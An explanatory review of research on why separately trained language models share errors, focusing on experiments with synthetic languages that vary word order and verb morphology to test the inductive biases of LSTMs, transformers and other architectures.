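# Whether shared architecture makes language models agree: tests with synthetic languages

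## Three reasons why separately trained models might agree

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Dozens of companies and universities train their own models, which give the same answers to many questions and often make the same mistakes. The models could agree because their training texts describe the same world, because those texts overlap, or because nearly all of the models share a design that learns some patterns more easily than others. The influence of design is hard to test on commercial models, so linguists and computer scientists train small models on invented or altered languages and observe what each design learns easily.

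*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most extreme cases of agreement, between two models on a public leaderboard. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 had both answered about 14,000 exam questions with four options each. Both models were wrong on roughly 3,100 of the same questions (about 22%), and they chose the same wrong option on all but about four of those (99.87% agreement). If they had guessed at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched about a third of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, but a match this close suggests that there is one.

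The distinction matters to anyone who asks a second model to check the first. If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right about 98% of the time. If the second model is in effect a copy of the first, the figure stays at 80%. Real models' errors can be far from independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

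### What existing models can and cannot show

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard with four-option questions, the average was 60%, against 33% for random guessing. Across 349 models on a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, against about 13%. In a regression on the second set, sharing a developer was associated with a 6.6 percentage point increase in the agreement rate, and sharing an architecture with a 7.6 point increase. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

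The 7.6 points do not isolate the effect of design, because "architecture" in this data is the name of the software class that runs the model. One class, Qwen2ForCausalLM, covers Alibaba's Qwen models and also dozens of versions that outside developers made by training a Qwen model a little further. Those versions inherit Qwen's weights, and with them what Qwen learned from its training text. Controlling for the developer does not remove this inheritance, because the developers differ, and the regression contains no measure of training data. The label also separates models that share a basic design. The Llama and Qwen classes are both transformers, as are nearly all current language models, so two models with "different architectures" in this table are usually two transformers.

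*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison, between two models from one family, Falcon3, and transformers of similar accuracy from two other developers. One Falcon3 model is a transformer, and the other uses Mamba, a design that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every word. The paper's agreement score is 0 when two models agree as much as independent models of the same accuracy would, and its maximum is 1. Base models have learned only from raw text, while instruction-tuned models have also been trained on examples of how to respond to requests.

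| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.0619 | 0.1111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.0167 | 0.0665 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.0105 | 0.0582 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.0422 | 0.1730 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.0235 | 0.1584 |

Goel and colleagues concluded that architecture may matter less than training data and later tuning. The base models partly support this, since the two Falcons resemble each other most despite their different designs. But the Falcon transformer is more than twice as similar to the non-Falcon transformers as Falcon Mamba is, which is what a shared design would produce. Among the tuned models, the most similar pairs are transformers from different developers. The table includes only one Mamba model, and the two Falcons may not have been trained on the same text, so it is not enough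 to determine how much architecture matters. Goel and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

Some shared errors may have nothing to do with how the models learned. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors of 15 small models on rough numerical estimates correlate at 0.64 to 0.67 by measures that resist extreme values. Similar training text could produce this correlation, but so could peculiarities of the questions or mistakes in the answer key. In multiple-choice tests, one wrong option may also attract all the models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this in a study of 38 models. For each pair, they used the errors of the other 36 to estimate how attractive each wrong option was, and they still found more agreement than chance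 would give. However, this correction could also remove an effect of architecture, because if all 38 models favour a wrong option due to their common design, that preference becomes part of the baseline that is subtracted.

### World, data and architecture

Separating the causes requires changing each one while holding the others fixed. Nobody can do this for the data with large models. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that most well-known models draw on overlapping collections of web pages, books, code and Wikipedia, and that complete independence is not possible at that scale. However, the three causes lead to different predictions, which smaller experiments can test.

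Models might agree because their training texts describe the same world, meaning the same facts or, for grammar, the same rules that speakers follow. If this causes the agreement, models with different architectures and different training texts should still agree, as long as the texts are accurate, and their shared answers should mostly be true. If a country moves its capital, for example, models trained on later text should all name the new one.

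The data are the particular texts a model is trained on, including their errors, gaps and arbitrary emphasis. Suppose a widely copied encyclopedia article gives the wrong birth year for a composer. If the data cause the agreement, models trained on the article should repeat the wrong year regardless of their architecture, while models trained on other sources should not.

If architecture is the cause, models of one design should have the same biases even when they are trained on different texts, including texts about worlds in which different things are true. A model of another design should have different biases, even if it is trained on the same texts as one of them. These biases will show mainly on questions that the text leaves open or gives little evidence on, since ample evidence can override them.

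The causes can also combine. An architecture may make it easy for models to learn a pattern that happens to occur in one corpus, in which case the models agree only when they share both the architecture and the corpus. Detecting this requires training models under every combination of world, data and architecture.

### Inductive bias

A design could produce agreement through inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another when the training data allow both. For example, the training data might be three pairs of numbers, in which −1 goes with −1, 0 with 0, and 1 with 1. The rule "the output equals the input" fits all three pairs, and so does "the output is the cube of the input". For an input of 2, the first rule gives 2 and the second gives 8, and the data favour neither.

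A learner that can only fit straight lines will answer 2. Suppose the cube is the true rule, and two people independently build straight-line learners. One learner sees only the first two pairs and the other only the last two. Both give the same wrong answer, 2, because their makers built them to fit only straight lines.

Most biases are softer than this. A more flexible learner might compute a·x + b·x³, which can express both rules, and any values of a and b that add up to 1 will fit the three pairs. If training starts from a = b = 0 and adjusts both in small steps that reduce the error, they rise together and stop at one half each, so the answer for 2 is 5. If training starts from a = 1 and b = 0, the learner already fits the data, so nothing changes and the answer is 2. The formula is the same in both cases, but the starting point and the training procedure determine the answer, which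 is a reason to be careful about attributing a bias to architecture.

### The main designs

Nearly all the models in question learn by predicting the next word. Given "the dog chased the", a model might assign a probability of 0.3 to "cat", 0.1 to "ball", and smaller amounts to every other word in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually follows slightly more probable. Large models work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same. The designs differ in how they make earlier words available for the prediction.

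A simple recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, its state. At each word, it computes a new state from the old state and the current word. Information about the first word of a sentence has to pass through every later update, and it tends to fade over long stretches.

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with a separate memory and gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the memory to keep, overwrite and pass on. If a gate keeps 99% of a stored value at each step, about 61% remains after 50 words, but if it keeps only half at each step, almost nothing remains. Training adjusts the gates, so an LSTM can learn what to keep.

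A transformer keeps the earlier words separately available instead of compressing them into one running state. For each prediction, it compares the current position with all the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and combines their contents in proportion, an operation known as attention. A word 50 places back is as directly accessible as the previous one. Attention by itself treats the earlier words much like an unordered collection, so designers usually add explicit information about position. Recurrent networks might therefore favour languages in which related words stand close together, while transformers might be less sensitive to distance, but this is a guess based on the architecture that only training can test.

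Strictly speaking, architecture means only this wiring. It excludes the training objective (such as predicting the next word or filling in blanks), the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the size of the network and the data. Authors often use the word more loosely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, calls the agreement striking because the three have different architectures, then offers their architectural similarity as transformers as a possible explanation. Both remarks can be true because they use the word in different senses. In experiments, if a transformer and an LSTM differ in size and optimizer as well as wiring, a difference in what they learn can't be attributed to the wiring alone.

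### Measuring what a model has learned

The usual score is perplexity, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average surprisal per word on text it was not trained on. The surprisal of a word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A model that gives every actual next word a probability of 1/4 has an average surprisal of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, the same as if it gave equal probability to four possible words each time.

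No model can reach a perplexity of 1 on a partly random language. The entropy floor is the lowest average surprise that any model could reach. If every word of a language is a fair coin toss between "ba" and "du", the floor is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and the best possible perplexity is 2. Comparing perplexities across two languages can mislead unless their floors are equal or the experimenter corrects for the difference.

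Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of the first probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, and it is 0 when the two sets are identical. In the coin-toss language, a model that always gives "ba" 0.8 and "du" 0.2 has an average surprise of 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5. The divergence from the true probabilities to the model's is 0.22, which equals the amount by which the model's average surprise exceeds the floor.

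A second model with the opposite preference, 0.2 for "ba" and 0.8 for "du", would also have a perplexity of 2.5 and be equally far from the truth, but the two models would disagree about every word, with a divergence of 0.83 between them. Perplexity measures ease of learning, so two models can have equal perplexities and still disagree. Counting matching answers can also mislead. In an example from Goel and colleagues, one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and the other gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Their top choices differ, but the divergence between them is less than 0.001.

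### Why invent a language

Nobody knows the true probability of the next word in English, so nobody can compute the floor or a model's distance from the truth. Experimenters can compute both for an artificial language in which every sentence comes from a grammar they wrote. They commonly use a probabilistic context-free grammar, or PCFG, which is a set of rewriting rules with probabilities. One rule might turn a verb phrase into a verb and an object with probability 0.7, and another might turn it into a verb alone with probability 0.3. Multiplying the probabilities of the rules used to build a sentence gives the probability of that construction. If the sentence can be built in several ways, its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those constructions.

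In a synthetic language, the grammar takes the place of the world. To change the world, an experimenter changes a rule of the grammar, for instance by putting objects before verbs instead of after them. To change only the data, the experimenter draws new sentences from the same grammar. To change only the architecture, the experimenter trains an LSTM on the same sentences as a transformer. The training sets can't share web pages, and the answer key can't contain accidental errors.

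Known probabilities also allow a direct test of shared error. Subtracting a sentence's true log-probability from the model's gives a residual. If two transformers trained on separate samples overrate the same sentences, while an LSTM trained on one of those samples does not, this suggests that something in the transformer setup causes the shared error. Most experiments with artificial languages report perplexity or a similar score and never compare residuals between models, so they provide only indirect evidence about agreement. The languages are also far simpler than English, and a preference that determines what a model learns from a language of a few hundred words may have little effect after training on a large part of the web.

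## Building languages from a grammar whose word order can be switched

English puts the object after the verb, and Japanese puts it before. If a model had lower perplexity on English than on Japanese, word order might not be the reason, because the two languages also differ in how they mark subjects, whether verbs agree with them, and what people write about. White and Cotterell (2021) avoided this problem in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* by inventing 64 languages that share one vocabulary and differ only in word order. They trained LSTMs and transformers on all 64. The LSTMs did about equally well on every language, while the transformers did clearly better on some than on others.

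### Deriving a sentence

The languages come from a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), in which each rule replaces a label for a kind of phrase with a sequence of words and labels. The probabilities of the rules for each label add up to 1. To produce a sentence, a program begins with a starting label and keeps replacing labels, picking each rule according to these probabilities, until only words remain.

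Rycolab's code repository for *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* (2021) contains the full grammar. The grammar can produce the sentence "fusbender sub wogged", in which "fusbender" is an invented noun, "sub" marks the subject, and "wogged" is an invented past-tense verb.

The starting label, S, becomes either a singular subject and verb phrase or a plural subject and verb phrase, each with probability 1/2. Suppose the program picks the singular. The subject always becomes a noun phrase followed by "sub". A bare noun, a noun with an adjective, a noun with a relative clause, and a pronoun each have a weight of 1, and a noun phrase with a prepositional phrase has a weight of 0.2, so the probability that the noun phrase is a bare noun is 1/4.2, or about 0.24. The verb phrase is in the past tense with probability 1/3, and a past-tense verb phrase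 has no object with probability 1/2.

Multiplying these gives about 0.02, so roughly one sentence in 50 has this structure. The list has 162 singular nouns, so about one sentence in 8,000 has this structure with "fusbender" as its noun, and specifying the verb as well makes it rarer.

### The six switches

Some of the rules have a switch. Changing it from 0 to 1 reverses the order of the parts of the phrase but doesn't change the rule's probability. If the switch on the first rule is at 1, the example becomes "wogged fusbender sub", which is as probable as before.

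White and Cotterell describe the settings by where the head of a phrase goes. The head is the part that the rest of the phrase depends on, such as the verb in "eat apples" or the noun in "small cat". A setting of 0 puts the head last, and a setting of 1 puts it first.

| Switch | 0 (head-final) | 1 (head-initial) | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | subject before the verb phrase | subject after the verb phrase | 0 |
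| VP | object before the verb | object after the verb | 1 |
| Comp | "that" at the end of its clause | "that" at the start of its clause | 1 |
| PP | prepositional phrase before its noun, with the preposition last | prepositional phrase after its noun, with the preposition first | 1 |
| NP | adjective before the noun | adjective after the noun | 0 |
| Rel | relative clause before its noun | relative clause after its noun | 1 |

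Six switches with two positions each give 2⁶ = 64 grammars, which White and Cotterell name by their switch settings. English is roughly 011101, Japanese 000000 and Spanish 011111. The example below shows one of White and Cotterell's sentences in three of the languages, with a version in English words that leaves out the subject and object markers.

| Grammar | Sentence | In English words |
|---|---|---|
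| 000000 | me ob povify rel fusbenders sub serds sub povicateda sa strovokicizeda | me know who neighbours dogs barked that said |
| 011101 | fusbenders rel povify me ob sub strovokicizeda sa serds sub povicateda | neighbours who know me said that dogs barked |
| 111111 | strovokicizeda sa povicateda serds sub fusbenders rel povify me ob sub | said that barked dogs neighbours who know me |

The sentence has no adjective or prepositional phrase, so the NP and PP switches don't affect it, and it has only 16 different orders across the 64 languages.

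The S and VP switches determine the basic order of subject, object and verb: SOV for 00, SVO for 01, OVS for 10 and VOS for 11. The grammar can't produce the other two orders, VSO and OSV, because it keeps the verb and its object together in one phrase, so the subject can't come between them. *GCG-Based Artificial Languages for Evaluating Inductive Biases of Neural Language Models* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2025) reports that about 8% of the world's languages use those two orders, and adds them by using a categorial grammar instead. Researchers still use switch-coded languages, for instance in *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (2026), which covers 32 word orders and also tests models on longer sentences.

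### Why the comparison is causal

White and Cotterell sampled one set of sentences from the base grammar for all the languages and kept each sentence's tree, the record of which rules produced it. For each of the 64 switch settings, a program then reversed the parts of each tree that the setting specified. This produced 64 parallel corpora in which equivalent sentences have the same length and the same words, grouped into the same phrases. Equivalent sentences also went into the same training, development or test set in every language.

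These languages have the same topics, vocabulary and sentence lengths, and differ only in word order. If transformers score worse on one than on another, the word order must have caused the difference. No comparison of English with Japanese could support this conclusion. The conclusion does depend on the training procedure.

The comparison is fair only if the languages have the same entropy floor, which is the lowest average surprisal a model can reach. They will if the reordering is invertible, meaning that anyone who knows the rule could recover the original sentence from the reordered one, because each sentence then keeps its probability. If the reordering merges sentences, the floor drops. Suppose a language has two sentences, "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs", each with probability 1/2. Its floor is 0.69 nats per sentence. Putting the words in alphabetical order turns both sentences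 into "cats chase dogs", and the floor drops to 0. A model would do better on the alphabetized language even with no bias towards alphabetical order.

*Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Ueda and colleagues, 2024) reuses the 64 languages and argues that the corpora all have the same probabilities under their own grammars, so any difference in difficulty must come from the model. The probabilities are the same for the trees, but an ordinary language model is trained only on the words, and the switches can give two trees the same string of words. In 000000, "bridge near dog ob saw rel man" can describe a man near a bridge who saw a dog, or a man who saw a dog that was near a bridge. In 011101, the object marker shows where the object ends, so the first meaning is written "man rel saw dog ob near bridge" and the second "man rel saw dog near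 bridge ob". The floors on difficulty may therefore differ slightly between languages. The difference is probably small, since the grammar adds a prepositional phrase less than 5% of the time when it expands a noun phrase, but White and Cotterell don't report the floors.

### Training the models

White and Cotterell generated 100,000 sentences for each grammar and divided them into 10 splits of 10,000. Each split had 8,000 sentences for training, 1,000 for development (deciding when to stop training) and 1,000 for testing. They trained one LSTM and one transformer on each split, for a total of 1,280 models across the 64 grammars, and averaged the test perplexity over the 10 splits. A training set of 8,000 sentences is tiny by current standards, but the vocabulary is small too.

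In the Rycolab scripts, the LSTMs and transformers use the same optimizer, learning rate and stopping rule. This rules out several explanations for a difference between them, although settings that suit one design may not suit the other. The paper does not report network sizes, so size could also contribute.

### The mixed-effects model

The 64 averages show which languages are hard but not which switches make them hard. To estimate this, White and Cotterell fitted a linear mixed-effects model to the scores of individual sentences:

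*L*ₙₖ = **S**ₖ · **β** + *u*ₙ + *ε*

*L*ₙₖ is the perplexity of sentence *n* in grammar *k*. **S**ₖ is a list of 21 numbers that describes the grammar, with one for each of the six switches and one for each of the 15 pairs of switches. The Rycolab code represents a switch at 0 as −1 and a switch at 1 as +1. For a pair, it multiplies the two numbers, so the result is +1 if the switches match and −1 if they differ. In 011101, for example, the S switch is −1 and the VP switch is +1, so the pair is −1.

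**β** is the list of 21 coefficients to estimate, one for each of those numbers. If the coefficient for the VP switch were 2 and its pairs' coefficients were 0, moving objects from before the verb to after it would raise the predicted perplexity by 4, from 2 below the midpoint to 2 above it. The coefficient for a pair measures the effect of two kinds of phrase having their heads on the same side.

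The term *u*ₙ is the difficulty of the sentence itself. A long sentence full of rare words may be hard in any order, so all 64 versions of a sentence share the same *u*ₙ, which keeps this difficulty from obscuring the effect of the switches. The values of *u*ₙ follow a normal distribution around 0. The last term, *ε*, is random variation specific to one sentence in one grammar.

### Results

The LSTMs had almost the same average perplexity on all 64 grammars, and all 21 of their coefficients were small. The transformers' perplexity varied considerably from grammar to grammar, and several of their coefficients were much larger. White and Cotterell estimated the error on each average at about 0.25 to 0.5 points of perplexity. El-Naggar and colleagues later found the same contrast between LSTMs and transformers using their own synthetic languages.

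Neither design's performance matched how common each word order is among human languages. The LSTMs did almost equally well on all word orders. The transformers did about as well on OVS languages, which are very rare, as on SOV languages, which are the most common. Human languages also tend to put heads mostly first or mostly last. A model with the same tendency would do better when switches match, so most of its pair coefficients would be negative. Among the transformers' larger pair coefficients, those for S with VP and S with Comp were negative, but those for VP with Comp, VP with Rel and NP with Rel were positive.

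It is less clear whether transformers did better with heads first or heads last. White and Cotterell define a positive coefficient for a single switch as worse performance on head-initial order, so a negative coefficient means better performance on it. All six single-switch coefficients for the transformers were negative, but White and Cotterell contradict their definition by interpreting these as better performance on head-final order. The Rycolab repository does not resolve the contradiction, because it contains no results, and its script analyses the negative of each sentence's summed word scores, whereas the paper describes perplexities. If the scores had the wrong sign, the pair coefficients would also need reversing. They would still be a mixture of positive and negative, so the finding that transformers have no general preference for consistent languages does not depend on the sign.

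### What this implies for agreement

Transformers may share a preference that LSTMs lack. Each transformer average comes from ten networks trained on separate samples, and the differences between grammars were large compared with the error, so one unusual training set is unlikely to explain the pattern. However, the training scripts do not set a different random seed for each run, so the ten networks may have started from similar weights, which can also produce a shared preference.

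The study did not compare the models' outputs. Two transformers that both have trouble with 111111 could give too much probability to different words. On an easy language, they might agree closely only because both are near the true probabilities, and an accurate LSTM would then agree with them too.

The design makes the missing comparison difficult to add afterwards. Each network was tested only on the 1,000 test sentences from its own split, so two transformers trained on the same grammar were not scored on a common test set. The LSTM and the transformer from the same split did share test sentences, so the two designs could be compared. Finding out whether transformers agree with each other more than with LSTMs would require running all the networks on one common set and comparing their residuals.

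### An earlier study that found a preference in LSTMs

The flat result for LSTMs conflicts with *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, in which Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019) found that word order affects LSTMs' performance. They took English sentences that experts had parsed by hand and moved the subjects and objects to produce versions of English with each of the six basic orders. They then removed a verb from each sentence and trained bidirectional LSTMs, which read the words on both sides of the gap, to predict whether the verb's subject and object were singular or plural. The results are averages over four networks for each order.

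An attractor is a noun that stands between the verb and its subject and differs from the subject in number. In "the man the apples eats", the plural "apples" is an attractor for the singular subject "man". The attractor column counts only subjects and objects of verbs.

| Order | Subject accuracy | Sentences with an attractor for the subject | Object accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO | 95.4% | 13.2% | 87.3% |
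| SOV | 90.6% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
| VOS | 89.5% | 69.5% | 84.0% |
| VSO | 95.1% | 6.7% | 82.8% |
| OSV | 93.6% | 14.8% | 78.9% |
| OVS | 95.7% | 8.1% | 83.7% |

SVO was easier than SOV for both subjects and objects, but subject accuracy was highest for OVS, so the networks didn't simply prefer English word order. Subject accuracy was lowest in the two languages with the most attractors. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the networks have a recency bias, meaning that they tend to link the verb to the nearest candidate.

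They tested this directly by training networks on only the sentences without an object in the SOV and VOS languages. These sentences fit two rules equally well. Under one, the subject is the core noun phrase nearest to the verb. Under the other, it is the first core noun phrase in SOV, or the last in VOS, wherever the object is. The networks then had to predict the subject's number in sentences with an object between the subject and the verb. When the object had the same number as the subject, they were right 92.8% of the time in SOV and 94.0% in VOS. When it had the opposite number, accuracy fell to 60.3% and 48.3%. Other nouns in between reduced accuracy much less, to 79.2% and 83.1%.

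This is closer to evidence about agreement than the perplexities are, because the training data did not determine the answer and the networks often chose the same wrong rule. The spread across the four networks was only 2 to 4 points, so they made this mistake at similar rates. Ravfogel and colleagues did not report whether the networks made it on the same sentences. They also tested no transformers, so the bias may not be specific to LSTMs.

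White and Cotterell attribute the conflict to the English that remained in the altered sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues moved subjects and objects but left the order inside each phrase alone, so adjectives still came before nouns and relative clauses after them. In human languages, the order inside phrases tends to go with the basic order of the sentence. A language that combines English phrase order with Japanese sentence order might therefore be harder to learn than a consistent one, which would give SVO an unfair advantage. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why OVS had the highest subject accuracy.

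The tasks also differ. Predicting the number of a subject tests one relationship in the sentence, while perplexity averages over every word, so an LSTM could often choose the wrong verb form after an attractor without much effect on its perplexity.

Another possible reason is that White and Cotterell's languages always mark subjects and objects. When Ravfogel and colleagues added suffixes to nouns to show their role and number, subject accuracy rose from 89.5% to 98.9% in VOS and from 95.7% to 99.5% in OVS, so the gap between the worst and best orders shrank from 6.2 points to 0.6. White and Cotterell's markers show only the role, but that may be enough to remove most of an LSTM's difficulty with word order. If so, the flat result would not apply to languages without such markers.

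### A later test with GPT-2

In *Analyzing the Linguistic Priors of Language Models with Synthetic Languages*, Tosolini and Blevins (2025) also used a PCFG, but they varied verb endings instead of word order. Their languages had between 1 and 64 verb classes, each with its own six endings for person and number, much as Spanish verbs in -ar and -er take different endings. They trained 800 copies of GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million parameters, on between 100 and 1 million sentences. Half the copies started from random weights and half from weights already trained on English. They tested whether a model gave a lower perplexity to a correct sentence than to the same sentence with a wrong verb ending.

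Models learned faster when a language had fewer verb classes. With one class, randomly initialized models chose the right person and number 76.2% of the time after 100 sentences, but with 64 classes they needed 10,000 sentences to do about as well. After a million sentences, accuracy was at least 97.5% in every language on verbs from the training set, but lower on new verbs. When a wrong ending came from another verb class, randomly initialized models were right only about half the time on new verbs, even after seeing one correct example. Tosolini and Blevins conclude that the models had memorized verbs and endings without learning the general pattern.

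The models' faster learning of languages with fewer classes may not reflect a bias of transformers. A language with 64 classes has 384 endings and a language with one class has six, so any learner would probably need more data for the first. White and Cotterell's reordered corpora avoid this problem because each contains nearly the same information. Tosolini and Blevins also tested only one architecture, so their results cannot separate the effect of the transformer design from the effect of the task. They did find that earlier data had an effect, because models that had already learned English were slower to learn the correct person and number endings on verbs from the training set.

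The models' accuracy scores also don't show how often they agree. Models that guess at random between two endings for the new verbs will each be right about half the time, and any two of them will agree on about half of the verbs. Models that all choose the same endings will agree on every verb, but they will also be right half the time if those endings are correct for half of the verbs.

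## Testing models on longer sentences than they were trained on

White and Cotterell found that neither LSTMs nor transformers do best on the word orders most common among human languages. Kuribayashi and colleagues suspected that standard models lack the limitations that shaped those languages. People have a small working memory, and they seem to work out the structure of a sentence as they hear it. If languages have evolved to be easy for people to process, a model with similar limitations should do better on common word orders than on rare ones.

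To test this, they trained 23 types of model on a slightly different set of 64 languages. They lacked worldwide statistics on where languages put words like "that", so they replaced the Comp switch with one that sets whether subject and object markers come before or after the noun. For each language, they trained five models of each type on 16,000 sentences and compared the models' perplexities with the word orders of 1,616 human languages.

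They measure typological alignment, the correlation between a model's perplexity on each word order and the share of the world's languages that use that order. A negative correlation means the model is aligned, because its perplexity is lower on common orders. Later studies use this convention, but Kuribayashi and colleagues reverse the sign.

### Memory limits and parsing strategies

Among the standard neural models, the simple recurrent network has the most limited memory and the transformer the least. Other models learned to predict a sentence's structure as well as its words. Their training data showed each sentence as a series of steps, such as opening a noun phrase, producing a word and closing the phrase. A model using a top-down strategy opens a phrase before producing any part of it, while one using a left-corner strategy opens it only after completing the first part. In theory,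 the left-corner strategy has trouble with the same sentences people do, such as "the rat the cat chased escaped", where one clause interrupts another.

Most types of model were aligned to some degree, but the standard LSTM was not. Left-corner models were generally better aligned than top-down models and models that predicted only words. A tighter memory limit did not significantly improve alignment in a regression on all the models. It did when Kuribayashi and colleagues left out the models that treat parsing steps as ordinary text, but this is weaker evidence because they had already seen that those models did not fit the pattern.

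Even the models with human-like limits did not reproduce the frequencies of the basic word orders. They assigned low perplexity to OVS, which is very rare, and high perplexity to SVO, which is common. The match between perplexity and frequency came mostly from the order inside phrases.

Another of their results is more relevant to agreement between models. Transformers tended to do better when heads came last, and LSTMs when heads came first. Among the models that treat parsing steps as text, architecture seemed to affect this preference more than parsing strategy did. The result also supports White and Cotterell's statement that their transformers did better on head-final orders, but contradicts their definition of the coefficients, which implies the opposite.

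### Why similar test sentences can hide a bias

Both studies tested models on sentences from the same distribution as the training sentences, so a model can do well without having learned the right rule. In the earlier example with pairs of numbers, a test on −1, 0 and 1 can't show which of the two rules a learner has adopted, but a test on 2 can.

Suppose no training sentence is longer than eight words. One model might learn that a sentence ends when it is grammatically complete. Another might learn this and also that no sentence is longer than eight words. The two models make the same predictions for every sentence of up to eight words. On a 12-word sentence, the second model predicts an end after the eighth word, so it gives the ninth word a very low probability and its perplexity rises.

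Length generalization, the ability to handle longer inputs than those in training, does not depend on architecture alone. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that a transformer can learn to handle longer inputs on one task if it also trains on longer examples of a related task.

### Ninety-six languages from a categorial grammar

In *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025) trained models on short sentences and tested them on longer ones. Their languages come from a generalized categorial grammar, in which each word has a category that specifies what it combines with and on which side. The English verb "chased" has the category (S\NP)/NP, which means that it combines with a noun phrase on its right (/NP) and then another on its left (\NP) to form a sentence (S). In an SOV language, the same verb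 has the category (S\NP)\NP, so both noun phrases go on its left. Changing the word order only requires changing the direction of the slashes.

The grammar also has a permutation rule, which lets a verb take its noun phrases in a different order while keeping each on its own side. This makes it possible to build phrases such as "man whom I met", where the object of "met" stands at the front:

1. The permutation rule changes "met" from (S\NP)/NP to (S/NP)\NP, so it can combine with its subject first.
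2. "I met" then has the category S/NP, a sentence that still lacks a noun phrase on its right.
3. "Whom" has the category (NP\NP)/(S/NP), so it combines with "I met" on its right.
4. "Whom I met" has the category NP\NP, so it combines with "man" on its left to make a noun phrase.

In a phrase like "man whom Kim said that I met", any number of words can separate "man" from "met". White and Cotterell's languages have no relative clauses of this kind.

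El-Naggar and colleagues added a seventh switch, for the order of subject and object, which makes VSO and OSV possible. Seven switches would give 128 languages, but the new one has an effect only when the verb comes first or last of the three. That leaves six basic orders with 16 languages each, or 96 in total.

For each language, a program listed the possible sequences of word categories up to ten words long, and a parser kept the grammatical ones. The program then filled these with random words. The training set had 80,000 sentences of 3 to 8 words, with equal numbers of each length. The three test sets had 20,000 sentences each, with lengths of 3 to 8, 9 to 10, and 11 to 20 words. To make the longest sentences, the program combined two shorter ones, often with a conjunction, so these sentences test how well a model handles "and" as well as length.

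Unlike White and Cotterell's languages, these do not contain the same sentences in different word orders. An SVO language can have sentences like "Kim washed and Sandy ate apples", in which two verbs share a final object, but the SOV languages have no equivalent. The languages may therefore have different entropy floors, so some of the variation in perplexity may come from the languages themselves.

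### How alignment changes with length

El-Naggar and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a transformer on each language, with three random seeds each. The LSTM's average perplexity on the six basic orders ranged only from 38.4 to 39.1 on the short test, but from 131.9 to 207.5 on the longest. Typological alignment changed as well:

| Model | 3–8 words | 9–10 words | 11–20 words |
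|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| LSTM | −0.14 | −0.31 | −0.33 |
| Transformer | −0.28 | −0.10 | −0.19 |

A correlation across 96 languages must be at least about 0.20 in size to be statistically significant by the usual two-sided test. The transformer's correlation reaches this threshold only on the short sentences, the LSTM's only on the two longer sets, and the simple recurrent network's only on the longest set. The transformer therefore looks the most human-like of the three on the short sentences and the least human-like on the longest.

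El-Naggar and colleagues conclude that limited working memory makes a model favour common word orders, since the simple recurrent network has the least memory and the best alignment on long sentences. However, that network is also by far the smallest model, with 49,000 parameters compared with 462,000 for the transformer and 3.5 million for the LSTM, so its alignment could be due to its size. The effect is also moderate, because a correlation of −0.43 accounts for only about 19% of the variation.

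Kuribayashi and colleagues found an advantage for some memory-limited models on sentences like those in training, but the short test does not replicate it. El-Naggar and colleagues suggest that this may be because their training sentences were much shorter.

The frequencies are uncertain too. Databases lack information on many languages, and when an entry is missing, researchers split that language's count among all the word orders it might have.

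### Relative clauses and grammaticality judgments

Results on particular constructions were mixed. El-Naggar and colleagues tested relative clauses inside other relative clauses, as in "fruits which pasta which John promised nibbles received wall". (The words are random, so the sentences make no sense.) They found no significant alignment for the transformer (−0.05), the LSTM (+0.09) or the simple recurrent network (+0.13). They suggest that the models may have failed to learn such a complex structure. They also tested relative clauses that contain a verb such as "said", as in "fruits which John said that pasta nibbles received wall". There the transformer was the best aligned, at −0.24, compared with −0.18 for the simple recurrent network and −0.04 for the LSTM.

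They also tested whether a model gives a higher probability to a correct sentence than to one with a single error. In one test, the error was a wrong marker, such as "mango o controls owl o" instead of "mango ga controls owl o", where "ga" marks the subject and "o" the object. All three designs gave the correct sentence the higher probability about 97% of the time. In the other test, an intransitive verb such as "evolves" replaced a transitive one such as "escorts". Accuracy was 81% for the transformer, 85% for the LSTM and 77% for the simple recurrent network.

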